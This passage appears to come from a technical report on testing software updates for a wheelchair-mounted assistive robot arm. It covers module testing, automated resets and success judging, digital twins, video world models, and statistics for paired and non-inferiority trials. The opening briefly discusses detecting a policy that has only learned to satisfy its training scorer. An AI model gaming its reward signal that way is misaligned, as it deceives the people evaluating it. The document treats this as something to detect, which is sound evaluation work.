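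Wan and colleagues propose checking for this with several scorers that played no part in training. Developers give these scorers the attempts that the training scorer marked as successes, and report the share they reject. A policy that has only learned to satisfy its training scorer should fail this check.

In the invented home, the robot's software should label each recording as training or test at the time of recording, and keep test recordings out of both the training set and the replay buffer. Engineers can train on a failed test if they need to, but they should then retire that layout and add a new one. The caregiver could also accidentally leak a test layout into the training data. If a tape mark on the table shows where the cup goes for the test, the caregiver may naturally put the cup there every day, and the corrections will then contain the test layout.

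### Can testers skip any of the combined tests?

Household requests often require several skills in sequence. Fetching a drink, for example, may mean opening the fridge, taking out a bottle and bringing it to the user. Testing every such sequence takes far longer than testing each skill once. Qin and colleagues studied whether tests of individual skills can replace some tests of full sequences.

The researchers simulated a two-armed robot that puts a peg in a hole. They split the task into four phases (reach, grasp, lift and place) and trained a separate network, or module, for each. To imitate successive updates, they trained every module four times from different random starting points. They then swapped one version of a module for another, kept the rest of the chain unchanged, and ran the old and new chains from the same 100 starting positions to isolate the effect of the swap.

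One module mattered far more than the others. When each module controlled the whole task alone, one version of the reach module succeeded in 88.0% of attempts, while none of the other 15 modules exceeded 32.0%. In one comparison, chains succeeded 70.5% of the time with this reach module and 18.1% without it. Yet the average effect of swapping reach modules was indistinguishable from zero, because some swaps raised the success rate by up to 55 points and others lowered it by up to 59.

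A strong module helps only if the robot gets far enough to use it. In a second task, opening a door, a strong grasp module raised the chain's success rate from 0% to 83.3%, but a strong module for the last phase left it at 0% because the earlier phases had already failed. Testers in a home should therefore test the early phases of a chain first, such as opening the fridge before carrying the bottle.

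The researchers also tried a signal that takes less work to compute, the distance between one module's actions and those of its sibling modules. The strong reach module ranked only third of four by this measure, and the most unusual reach module succeeded alone in only 3% of attempts. A tester therefore can't assume that the skill whose motion changed most matters most.

The study's best method, the hybrid selector, first compares how often the old and new modules succeed alone. If the rates differ by at least 10 percentage points, the selector accepts or rejects the update on that basis. Otherwise, it runs the whole chain. Its decisions matched the study's reference verdict for 39 of the 48 updates (81.25%), and it needed the chain test for only half of them.

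Retesting every chain matched the reference for only 75% of updates because the two used different rules. The reference counted an update as a regression unless the chain improved, while full retesting tolerated drops of up to five points. All 12 of its disagreements fell within that tolerance, as did the nine regressions that the hybrid selector missed. In feeding, a five-point drop would mean one more failure in every 20 bites. The ranking of the two methods depends on the number of trials. With 30 per test instead of 100, full retesting matched the reference for 85.4% of updates and the hybrid selector for 75.0%. A home would probably run fewer than 30, so the saving may not carry over.

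The study was also limited to simulation, and its 48 updates came from a single task. The researchers trained each version from scratch, whereas fine-tuning would probably cause smaller changes. Most importantly for the invented home, the modules were separate networks, whereas an update to a single VLA may change every skill. The method might let a tester skip some tests of chains, but every individual skill would still need testing.

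### How a robot can run its own tests

An engineer at a test bench watches each attempt, decides whether it worked and puts the objects back. Zhou and colleagues automated these steps for small tabletop arms. After each attempt, a vision-language model classifies the final camera image by answering a question such as "Is the drawer open?" A separate learned policy then resets the scene, and another classifier checks whether the reset worked. If several resets fail in a row, the system messages a person on call.

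Setting up a new scene takes about three hours of human work. Someone steers the arm for ten minutes to collect around 1,000 images for the classifier, and records 50 to 100 demonstrations for the reset policy. The researchers used a classifier only if it was right more than 95% of the time, and a reset policy only if it succeeded more than 95% of the time. After two months of use, both rates were still 96%. In one 24-hour run, an arm made about 850 attempts and needed human help three times.

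Across policies and tasks, the automatic success rates closely followed those from tests run by people, with an average correlation of 0.942, where 1 is a perfect match. But mistakes in the automatic tests could make a policy look better than it was. In a close review of 50 attempts, three went wrong because the reset failed and the classifier then recorded a false success. Automatic testing also recorded 12 successes in 50 attempts for one policy at folding a cloth, compared with three in 50 when people ran the tests.

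The researchers also had to protect the equipment. Software kept each arm inside a boundary, capped the effort of every joint and restarted motors that failed after a collision. They taped the drawer and the cloth to the table. After about eight hours of continuous work, the motors overheated and success rates fell, so the arms now rest for 20 minutes every six hours. In a home, someone could mistake the effects of a hot motor for a regression in the policy. Alternating between the incumbent and candidate policies during testing would expose both to the same wear and heat.

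Resets are harder when a task has several steps, because the robot can fail at any of them and each failure can leave the objects in different places. In *From Rollout to Reset*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train small reset skills, such as closing a drawer or putting a lemon back on its plate, and use a language model to choose their order. Their software also tracks objects during the attempt, so the lemon's position is still on record after the drawer closes. Over 100 attempts at four tasks, the system restored the scene 76% of the time, compared with 52% for the approach of Zhou and colleagues, though a person still had to step in for 25 of the attempts. It scored progress correctly 90% of the time, compared with 76% for the older approach. On three new tasks with the same objects, it restored 74.7% of scenes, compared with 1.3%.

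Other recent systems also reduce the work but still need a person. *REVOLVE* reports that automatic resets worked in 98.0% of trials across four real tasks, including pouring water, but people had refined the routine for each task by hand. In *Recova* (2026), a robot tries to recover from its own failures and an operator steps in when it can't, so one person can supervise several robots. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) describes a group of cheap arms that test policies in parallel, though resetting is still the main manual job. *ENPIRE* (2026) uses coding agents to reset scenes. For delicate tasks, they return the robot to the start of the hardest part, such as just before a pin goes into its hole. That saves time, but a regression test should start where the user's request starts, because the update may have broken the movements that lead up to the hardest part.

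Automatic scoring has improved too, at least on familiar robots. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a vision-language model to judge success from ten video frames and any final images from other cameras. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 95.2% on a robot that was also in its training data. GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% on the same test with only four frames. Chen's model reached only 78.2% on labs and robots that were not in its robot training data. A person who labeled 200 clips from public datasets found 65 of them too ambiguous to judge.

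A user's kitchen is more like an unfamiliar lab, and scoring errors there would make regressions look smaller. If a scorer has balanced accuracy b and makes each kind of error at the same rate on both versions, a true drop of d points appears as a drop of (2b − 1)d. With a balanced accuracy of 78.2%, a 20-point drop would look like 11 points, and with 95.2% it would look like 18. An installer could reduce this distortion by training a classifier for the particular home, as Zhou and colleagues did for each scene. They also found that a person can check the results of 50 attempts in one or two minutes, which a caregiver could do. Neither check would show how hard the arm pressed, so sensors still have to supply the harm measures.

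### Which tests can run overnight?

Because the arm is mounted on the user's wheelchair, she is within its reach during almost any daytime test. The obvious time for automatic tests is when she is in bed and the caregiver has parked the chair in another room with the door closed. But then she can't ask the arm to pull up her blanket that night. The chair also has to stay where it is, so each night's tests can cover only the skills the arm can perform in that room.

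Tasks that the robot can undo are the easiest to run overnight. It can switch a lamp on and off or raise and lower the blinds, much as the lab arms opened and closed a drawer. It can also pick up a soft object and drop it, provided the object doesn't roll away. A dummy head with force sensors, fixed to the headrest where the user's head would be, allows dry runs of drinking, feeding, wiping and scratching with an empty cup and a clean spoon. A speaker can play a recording of the user saying the stop command. The reset policy must be validated separately before any of this, because it is another learned program moving the same arm.

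Other tests are a bad idea while everyone is asleep. If the robot fails to close the fridge, the door stays open until morning. The robot also shouldn't handle hot liquids or glass then, especially if someone in the home can't get up to deal with an accident.

Failed resets would limit how much testing the robot gets done. Zhou and colleagues needed a person to step in about once every eight hours for simple tasks, which would be about once a night. Jiang and colleagues needed help once every four attempts for multi-step tasks. Each attempt took about two minutes, so a robot that waited for help would typically stop after eight minutes. If a person would have to pick up a spoon, the software should move on to a skill that doesn't need it instead of waking the caregiver. It should also save the tests most likely to get stuck for last.

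A person has to be there for tests with water or food, for spreading the blanket, and for taking rubbish back out of the bin. In the lab of Jiang and colleagues, resetting a scene by hand took 53 seconds on average, so resetting for 50 daytime trials would take about 44 minutes. If each attempt took as long as a bite did in the campus study by Nanavati and colleagues, the whole session would last between an hour and a half and nearly three hours. The caregiver could spread that over several days while the incumbent policy stays in service.

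Even then, a dummy can't flinch, cough or lean toward the spoon, so the last tests of feeding, drinking, wiping and scratching have to involve the user herself. The candidate must first pass the same tests on the dummy, and someone who can stop the arm must be beside her.

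## How well does a simulated copy of the home predict the real robot?

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular home, robot and set of objects. In a twin, a tester could run a candidate policy hundreds of times without spilling a real drink or touching anyone. Twins have become good at ranking policies that clearly differ in how well they move rigid objects around a table. They are less reliable at ranking two versions of one policy, and researchers have barely tested them on cloth, food and faces, which matter most to the user in the invented home.

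### From a short video to a simulated room

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a simulated copy of a room in under an hour. Someone first films the room for two to five minutes, moving the camera slowly enough to capture every visible surface. A printed calibration board in the scene lets the software work out the true scale and which way is up.

The software then recreates the room's appearance using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a huge number of small, soft-edged disks. Each disk has a position, tilt, size, color and opacity. The software renders the disks from the viewpoint of each video frame, compares the result with the real frame, and adjusts the disks to reduce the difference. Once the disks match the video, the software can render the room from new viewpoints, including that of the robot's moving wrist camera.

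The disks supply only images, and a simulated gripper would pass straight through them. The software therefore extracts a mesh, a surface made of connected triangles, and loads it into a physics simulator that calculates contacts. Jain and colleagues film the robot separately and attach its disks to the rigid parts of the arm, so they move when the joints do. This is needed only once per robot.

A generative model produces a separate, complete 3D shape for each movable object from one or a few photographs, including sides the photographs don't show. A person then places the objects in the scene, estimates their masses and writes a success rule, for example that the cup must end up on the cutting board. All this takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

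A caregiver could film the kitchen but might struggle to build a simulation of it. In *Real2Worlds2Real* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent builds the simulated copy and refines it over several rounds. In the invented home, the agent would still have to guess what a camera can't see, such as how much the tall cup weighs when it is full.

### Two ways to score a twin

Researchers judge a twin by running several policies both in it and on the real robot, and comparing the success rates. Let Rᵢ be policy i's real success rate, Sᵢ its simulated success rate, and R̄ and S̄ the averages over all N policies. The Pearson correlation is

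r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²].

The correlation between simulated and real rates is 1 when they rise together in a straight line, and near 0 when they have no linear relationship. A constant error doesn't affect it, so a simulated copy that scores every policy 30 points too low can still have a correlation of 1.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the ranking mistakes are:

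MMRV = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[(Sᵢ < Sⱼ) ≠ (Rᵢ < Rⱼ)].

The last factor is 1 if the twin and the real robot put policies i and j in different orders, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest real difference among its misordered pairs, then averages those differences over all policies. Zero is the best score. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains that swapping two policies is penalized more heavily if their real performance differs a lot.

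Suppose a manufacturer tests three policies for the invented home.

| Policy | Real success | Success in the twin |
|---|---|---|
| General policy, never tuned for this home | 20% | 10% |
| Incumbent | 80% | 60% |
| Candidate | 70% | 65% |

The averages are 56.7 and 45. The numerator of the Pearson formula is 1,900 and the denominator is √(2,067 × 1,850), or about 1,955, so r is 0.97. The twin ranks the incumbent and the candidate in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 10 points, so MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.07. The twin rates the wrong policy higher in the only comparison that matters to the household, even though r and MMRV both look excellent. The high correlation comes almost entirely from the untuned policy, and r would be −1 without it.

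### Six rooms and their copies

Jain and colleagues built simulated twins of six real scenes at two universities. The tasks included stacking blocks, moving a sponge into a frying pan and putting a cup on a cutting board. They ran each VLA 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in its twin, giving partial credit for steps such as reaching and lifting. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst of the six scenes.

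Other predictors did much worse. A policy's error on recorded actions predicted its real performance poorly, as in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, nearly every policy scored between 90% and 95%, whether it performed well or badly on the real robot. The researchers also tried Ctrl-World, an open model that predicts video of the robot's actions. It often showed impossible events when the gripper touched something, and its MMRV was 0.22.

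These results are a good reason to copy the actual room. Jain and colleagues point out that the copy doesn't replace real trials, because simulators still model soft objects and complicated contact poorly.

### Can a twin tell the candidate from the incumbent?

Jain and colleagues tested copies of the policies in these twins, after training each copy for another 1,000 steps on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. The simulated data came from about 350 demonstrations in 15 other scenes. Without this extra training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, mainly because simulated images differ subtly from real ones. When the researchers showed one policy simulated images while a real arm carried out its actions, performance fell by about 25%. Performance did not fall when the images were real and the motion was simulated.

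The extra training could repair the fault that an update test is meant to find. Mixing in the policy's original training data is a form of experience replay, and Liu and colleagues found that a forgotten skill can come back quickly. If the cup update had damaged the lamp skill, the retrained copy in the twin might switch on the lamp while the version on the robot could not. The manufacturer could install the retrained copy on the robot, but would then have to repeat the real-world tests on it.

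The extra step may not always be necessary. In *DREAM* (2026), policies trained on real demonstrations ran unchanged in a simulated twin and on the robot, and the simulated and real results had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on the two tasks. But that test compared three different policy designs, which are easier to tell apart than two versions of one policy.

Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026), in *YUBI-Real2Sim*, come closer to the household's problem. For each of three tasks, they trained two policies based on π0.5 and compared them in three scenes, with 20 real and 80 simulated trials per policy in each scene. The simulated ranking matched the real one in eight of the nine comparisons. In the ninth, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, while the simulated ones were 37.5% and 73.75%. The real difference was a single success and may have been luck. But a tester would probably have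 believed the simulation's 36-point lead for the second policy, even though there was little or no real difference between the two.

A twin can also rank policies correctly but give the wrong success rates. Simulated success in *DREAM* was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real success. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), the twin ranked five policies in the same order as the real robot did, but scored every one of them too high. In Nishizawa and colleagues' work, simulated success rates were off by 31 points on average. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a policy with 95% success in the twin will have 95% success in the real kitchen. Statistical methods can correct such errors, but they need a few real trials alongside the many simulated ones.

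The simulator may also leave out the failure that prompted the update. Nishizawa and colleagues keep objects from gradually slipping out of the simulated gripper by attaching each object to it as soon as both fingers touch the object. This is reasonable for comparing policies at putting a pen in a box, but in the invented home it would make the tall cup seem secure in every grip, when the real gripper keeps tipping it.

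The manufacturer can catch such gaps by first running the incumbent in the twin and checking, skill by skill, whether the twin reproduces the successes and failures the robot has recorded in this home. If the incumbent often tips the tall cup in the kitchen but never does so in the twin, the twin's result for the candidate's grip is worthless, although its result for the blinds may still be useful. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) supports this check. Across three existing simulators and five VLAs, the simulators that ranked policies most accurately also tended to make them fail under the same conditions as in reality. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, but only one of the three simulators reproduced this, so a twin could also miss the robot's difficulty with a new cup.

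Even a perfect ranking of policies would not limit the harm that the best one could do. A twin may correctly rank the candidate above the incumbent even though both sometimes push a spoon too deep. Jain and colleagues score whether the robot reached, lifted and placed an object, but not how hard it pressed. Testers could also record force, but a force calculated from default friction settings and a guessed mass is only a rough estimate.

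A simulated copy of the home is more useful for rejecting a candidate policy than for approving one. *JoyAI-Sim* (2026) proposes running policies in a simulated copy before selected tests on the real robot. If the current policy switches on the lamp in 90% of simulated attempts and the candidate in 40%, someone should find out why before the candidate moves the real arm. If both score 90%, the candidate still needs the lamp test on the real robot.

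### Cloth, food and skin

The six scenes described above contained mostly rigid objects, but the user's robot also handles a blanket, a mouth wipe and soft food. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) simulated a plush toy and a rope as many small masses joined by springs. They set the springs' stiffness by filming a person handling each object and adjusting the simulation until the simulated motion matched the video.

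The researchers tested four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, on packing the toy into a box, threading the rope through a clip and pushing a rigid T-shaped block. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.94 for the toy, 0.90 for the rope and 0.92 for the block. The policies needed no extra training on simulated data, perhaps partly because the researchers corrected the colors of the phone scan to match the robot's own cameras. Without that correction, the correlation for the block fell to 0.53. When all the springs had the same stiffness, the correlation for the toy fell to 0.69.

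The researchers also used the twin to track individual policies through training. One policy's success at packing the toy peaked after 5,000 training steps and had declined sharply by 7,000, both in the twin and on the robot. This is encouraging for update testing because the simulator showed that more training had made a policy worse. However, the researchers had only 16 to 27 trials per version, so they could have missed smaller declines.

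A blanket might work in a simulator like this, since cloth can also be modeled with masses and springs, but someone would have to test it. Food is harder to simulate because a fixed network of springs doesn't break like a banana or flow like yogurt. The method also can't determine forces from video alone, because doubling every mass and stiffness in the model doubles the forces without changing the motion. A simulated blanket could therefore move exactly like the real one but pull on a feeding tube with the wrong force. To correct this, someone would have to weigh the real blanket or pull on it with a force sensor.

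In *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2026) pushed a robot arm into a medical training manikin, recorded the force at each depth, and adjusted a simulated body until it responded in the same way. The simulated body has soft tissue over a skeleton, and its joints move when the robot pushes them. They then tested robot controllers on touching, pushing and scrubbing the forearm, upper arm and abdomen, with limits of 35 newtons on the arm and 21 on the abdomen, which were 35% of published pain thresholds.

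The best controller completed 102 of 140 attempts (72.9%), but only 79 (56.4%) stayed within the force limits. A good simulated body could reveal excessive force before anyone gets hurt. Without training for the task, π0.5 never touched the correct part of the body.

Applying these numbers to the invented user would be a mistake. A manikin's surface is not skin, and the method allows a rigid head, so it can't show how a spoon would affect lips or a gripper would affect a cheek. *Modelling the human-exoskeleton interaction interface* (2026) cites a 2025 simulation of robot feeding with a soft head and a jointed jaw, which would suit her better. A passive simulated body would still react no more than a manikin does.

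Some evidence shows that training on simulated bodies can prepare a robot for real ones. *GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to generate people, furniture and robot motions from written descriptions, then trained policies on them. The policies were tested on two tasks, bathing the back and legs and scratching a forearm, and completed about 90% of attempts in simulation and about 80% with 12 volunteers. That gap is small for such a difficult transfer, but it is an average over 12 people, while a simulated copy of one home has to represent one woman in her own wheelchair, who may sit lower by evening.

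### When the furniture moves

According to *Bridging Simulation and Reality* (2025), a scan also goes out of date as soon as the robot starts moving things, and scanning again takes too long during a task. In a home, people move things all day, and an arm on a wheelchair has no fixed place in the room.

Adding new video to an old scan can make the simulated home less accurate. *SettleSplat* (2026) explains that an object which stood still in the earlier frames becomes part of the map, and many methods don't detect when later frames contradict it. A toaster that has been moved can then appear in both its old place and its new one, and a policy running in the simulation might steer around the one that isn't there.

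Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the simulated copy current. *CubifyGS* (2026) describes a map that treats each object separately, removes ghosts and keeps a library of objects to reuse when they reappear. *FOCUS* (2026) describes a system that revisits a room and updates its estimate of whether each object has changed. *LTGS* (2025) describes a way to update an old scan of a room with a few new photographs. That could work well in the invented home, because the twin has to be current only when there is a policy update to test, and the caregiver could take the photographs that day.

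A twin that looks realistic can still rank policies wrongly. When Nishizawa and colleagues deliberately left out a random 30% of the images from already narrower scans, results in the twin favored the right policy in six of nine comparisons instead of eight. They also tried to predict from standard image-quality scores which twins would rank policies wrongly. The best score was right in 32 of 45 cases, fewer than the 35 they would have gotten right by assuming that every twin was reliable.

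Removing private details from a scan can make the simulated copy less reliable. A full scan records medicines, family photographs and the layout of the bedroom, so a household might want to blur or delete parts of it. When Nishizawa and colleagues cut a hole in one simulated ceiling, far from the table where the robot was working, one policy's successes fell from 15 out of 80 attempts to 1, and the other's fell from 14 to 9. As a result, the wrong policy scored higher in the simulation. The robots' wrist cameras had a very wide view that often included the ceiling. A household that deletes a wall of photographs should therefore rerun the current policy in the edited copy to see whether its results change.

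Processing the scan at home would protect privacy better. Jain and colleagues reconstructed each scene in about 30 minutes on a high-end consumer graphics card, which fits in a desktop computer. The manufacturer could send the candidate policy to such a computer in the home and get back only the test results. But Nishizawa and colleagues used a data-center processor for their more detailed scans, and the caregiver's correction videos would probably have to go to a server for retraining anyway.

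### Predicting video instead of building a scene

A world model is trained to predict the results of a robot's actions, often as video. It needs no mesh, friction settings or separate model of each object. The policy receives an image and outputs a motion, the world model generates the next images, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers fine-tuned Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings to predict what four cameras would show as a two-armed robot moved. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy. The five basic tasks included putting grapes in a box and a snack bar in a lunch bag.

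Veo ranked the eight versions accurately on these familiar tasks, although the success rates it predicted were too low. The researchers then changed the scenes by adding a colored cloth, a small toy or a large toy, or by giving the robot an unfamiliar object to pick up. For the strongest policy, Veo's predictions of how much each change would matter correlated with the real results at 0.86, with an MMRV of 0.06. Veo correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce the success rate most. Policies were harder to compare on those objects because all of the policies did badly.

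Each attempt lasted only eight seconds, and the researchers describe generating consistent video of a minute or more as an unsolved problem. In the campus study by Nanavati and colleagues, a single bite typically took at least a minute. Veo also made mistakes when the gripper touched small objects. In one video, an object appeared that had not been in the scene before.

Some world models make the more dangerous mistake of showing a success that would not happen. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that a baseline model often turned failed grasps into completed tasks, especially for policies that rarely succeeded. Its own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a conventional simulator. In *ProWorld* (2026), training on recordings of failures had a similar effect. For a policy that never succeeded in reality, the line of best fit gave about 18% success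 before this training and about 11% after it. Automatic judges can add further errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) shows examples in which an AI judge reported success although almost nothing in the video had changed.

The best models come close to real success rates overall. ProWorld's correlation with real results was 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.33 for Ctrl-World. *Physical Canvas* (2026) covers touch as well as vision, and extra training on the physical state of the scene raised its average correlation from 0.60 to 0.89. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies over 90 sessions each. In that test, however, the model received each session's actions and only had to predict the outcome. A candidate policy that has never controlled the robot has no such sessions, and it may choose different actions when it reacts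 to the model's slightly wrong images.

A model with a good overall score can still predict the wrong failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models, not including Veo, mostly against a conventional simulator. The model that best predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.60 for success but only 0.05 for the stage at which policies failed. Repeating the reference runs gave correlations of 0.94 and 0.90, so chance explains little of the gap. In one task, a policy failed at grasping a small block in 66% of attempts, but in one world model it did so in only 6%, and most of the failures came at a later stage.

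The models were also bad at predicting how a small change in the scene would affect a policy. Turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across 60 such changes, 95.2% of the predictions underestimated the effect. In the invented home, a world model might therefore show the candidate succeeding with a cup at any angle when it can handle only a few.

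World models are more useful for finding dangers that nobody would want to stage. In the Veo study, the researchers used an image editor to add hazards to photographs of the robot's table, then let the policy act in the generated video. The simulated robot touched a person's hand with its gripper when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors still on the keyboard when told to close the laptop. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

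A manufacturer could do the same with a photograph of the invented kitchen, adding a steaming mug beside the tall cup or moving the user's head closer to the arm's path. If a video shows the candidate carrying the cup across her face, a tester can repeat the scene with the real arm, an empty cup and a dummy. The tester should do the dummy trials even if no video shows a problem, because the model may have rendered the contact incorrectly.

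## How many trials does it take to trust a result?

If the candidate policy switches on the lamp in all 20 of its test trials, its true success rate could still be as low as 86%. Because a robot can't run many trials in a home, someone has to work out before testing starts how large a drop in success rate the planned trials could reveal.

### What a clean record shows

Let p be a skill's true success rate, the share of trials that would succeed over a very long run. If the trials are independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row is p²⁰. Even a policy that succeeds only 90% of the time has a 12% chance of such a perfect record. By convention, testers rule out any p that would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time. Solving p²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.861, which is called a one-sided 95% lower bound.

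The same reasoning gives the number of clean trials needed to support a claim. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%, the tester needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, which means 299 trials without a failure. As a shortcut, n clean trials imply a failure rate below about 3/n.

The 100-trial plan for the invented home gave 15 trials to each skill that could hurt or cover the user's face and five to each of the others. If the candidate never failed, the tester could claim a success rate of at least 82% for feeding and only 55% for the lamp.

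Short tests also miss real damage. Suppose the cup update cuts the lamp skill's success rate from 95% to 80%. The chance of no failures in ten trials is then 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, and the chance of exactly one is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or 26.8%. The damaged skill therefore fails at most once about 38% of the time, compared with 91% for the undamaged skill. A tester who sees one failure in ten has learned very little about whether the update damaged the skill.

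Tests on real arms are noisy in this way. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) ran policies on a small arm from ten fixed object placements. Running the same policy through the ten placements a second time changed its score by 2 successes on average. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, ten trials measure a success rate near 90% to within about 19 percentage points either way, and 100 trials measure it to within about 6.

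### Running both versions from the same starting points

Because both versions run from the same layouts, a tester can compare them layout by layout, which makes each trial more informative. The layout can affect success more than the choice of policy does. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) compared two shirt-folding policies from five starting positions. Both policies always succeeded from three positions and mostly failed from another.

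The current policy's old scores are a poor substitute for testing it again. From four of those positions, one policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After someone reorganized the lab, it succeeded in none of eight. In a home, a good candidate policy could look broken because a caregiver moved a lamp between test days. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating the policies and not telling the evaluator which one is running. The robot's software could choose the order at random and hide it from the caregiver.

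Suppose the two versions each attempt the lamp from the same 30 layouts.

| | Candidate succeeds | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent succeeds | 20 | 7 |
| Incumbent fails | 1 | 2 |

McNemar's test leaves out the 22 layouts where both versions got the same result and uses only the eight where they differed. If the versions were equally good, each of those eight would be as likely to go against the candidate as for it, and the chance of seven or more going against it would be (8 + 1)/2⁸, or 3.5%. A tester using a 5% threshold would therefore conclude that the lamp skill has become worse. A test that treated the totals, 27 and 21 out of 30, as unrelated would give 5.2%, which is above the threshold.

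Pairing trials reduces the number needed, but detecting a small drop in performance still takes many. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) puts the requirement at 57 matched pairs for a 20-point difference. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) puts it at 600 to 1,500 pairs for a 5-point difference, and finds that recent VLA papers typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no worse"

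If the rule is to install the candidate unless it does significantly worse than the incumbent, weaker testing makes a bad update more likely to pass. With one trial per version, no drop could be statistically significant, so every update would pass.

Suppose the incumbent succeeds in 19 of 20 trials and the candidate in 16. With unpaired trials, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about 17% of the time if the two policies were equally reliable, so it isn't significant. But the data are also compatible with a true drop of about 30 percentage points. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with far more trials. A policy that put a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68% of 100 trials in one set of kitchen scenes and 59% in a set with more clutter, and none of the tests used could distinguish the two rates.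 If those were the true rates, detecting the difference would have taken about 500 trials.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin m, the largest drop in performance the household would accept. The tester then assumes the candidate is worse by m or more and approves it only if the results make that assumption implausible, so a candidate with too few trials fails.

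Suppose both versions get the same result from every layout. If the candidate were 10 percentage points worse, the versions would disagree in at least 10% of pairs, so the chance of n pairs without a disagreement would be at most 0.9ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% at n = 29. For a 5-point margin, the tester needs 59 such pairs.

However, good versions also fail sometimes. If each succeeds 95% of the time and their failures are unrelated, they disagree in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of pairs. An equally good candidate would then get through 29 pairs without a disagreement only about 6% of the time. A fairer test allows some disagreements and needs more pairs, roughly

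n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · q / m²,

where q is the share of pairs in which the versions disagree. The 1.645 limits the risk of approving a candidate that is worse by m to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an equally good candidate an 80% chance of passing. With q = 0.095, a 10-point margin takes about 59 pairs and a 5-point margin about 235.

The household has to set the margin before seeing any results, and can set a different one for each skill. Ten points may be tolerable for the blinds, where it means one more failed attempt in ten, but the margin for feeding should be smaller. The tester should also compare each candidate with a fixed older version as well as with the incumbent. Otherwise, ten updates could each pass a test with a five-point margin while losing just under five points, and together lower a skill's success rate by nearly 50 points.

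### Ten skills mean ten chances to be wrong

Suppose the update changed nothing, and the tester checks each of the ten skills with a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate. If the tests are independent, the chance of no alarms is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. So about 40% of such updates would trigger at least one alarm.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves each skill only 0.5% and makes real damage harder to detect. With 20 trials of a skill that normally succeeds 95% of the time, the 5% limit triggers an alarm at four failures and the 0.5% limit at five. If the skill has fallen to 80%, the 5% limit detects the drop 59% of the time and the 0.5% limit 37%. Holm's method, which *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) uses to compare 14 robot policies, is less strict. It holds the most suspicious result to the 0.5% limit, the next to 5% divided by nine, and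 so on, stopping at the first result that misses its limit.

In a home, a false alarm may only mean another night of testing, while a missed regression could hurt someone. A tester might therefore keep the more sensitive rule and retest any skill that raises an alarm. But the tester has to set the number of retests in advance, because a bad candidate that gets enough attempts will eventually pass.

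If the candidate must pass a non-inferiority test on every skill, the tester doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. A candidate that is too much worse at feeding has at most a 5% chance of passing the feeding test, whatever happens in the other nine. But this rule can reject good updates. If an equally good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only a 0.8¹⁰ = 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that to 80% with a 10-point margin would take about 127 pairs per skill, or 2,540 trials in all.

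### Stopping early without fooling oneself

If the candidate misses the lamp switch eight times in a row, finishing the other 50 trials is pointless. But a tester who applies a standard test after every trial and stops at the first significant result has many chances to be misled by luck. Snyder and colleagues confirmed in simulation that using a standard test this way produces more false alarms than it should.

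Their method, STEP, accounts for the repeated looks. The tester first sets a maximum number of trials and a total error rate, such as 5%, which STEP spreads evenly over the possible stopping points. After each trial of both versions, STEP uses only the number of trials so far and how often each version succeeded. It calculates in advance how likely each of these tallies would be if neither version were better. It then marks the least likely ones as reasons to stop, until it has used up the error allowed so far. During testing, the tester only has to look up the current tally.

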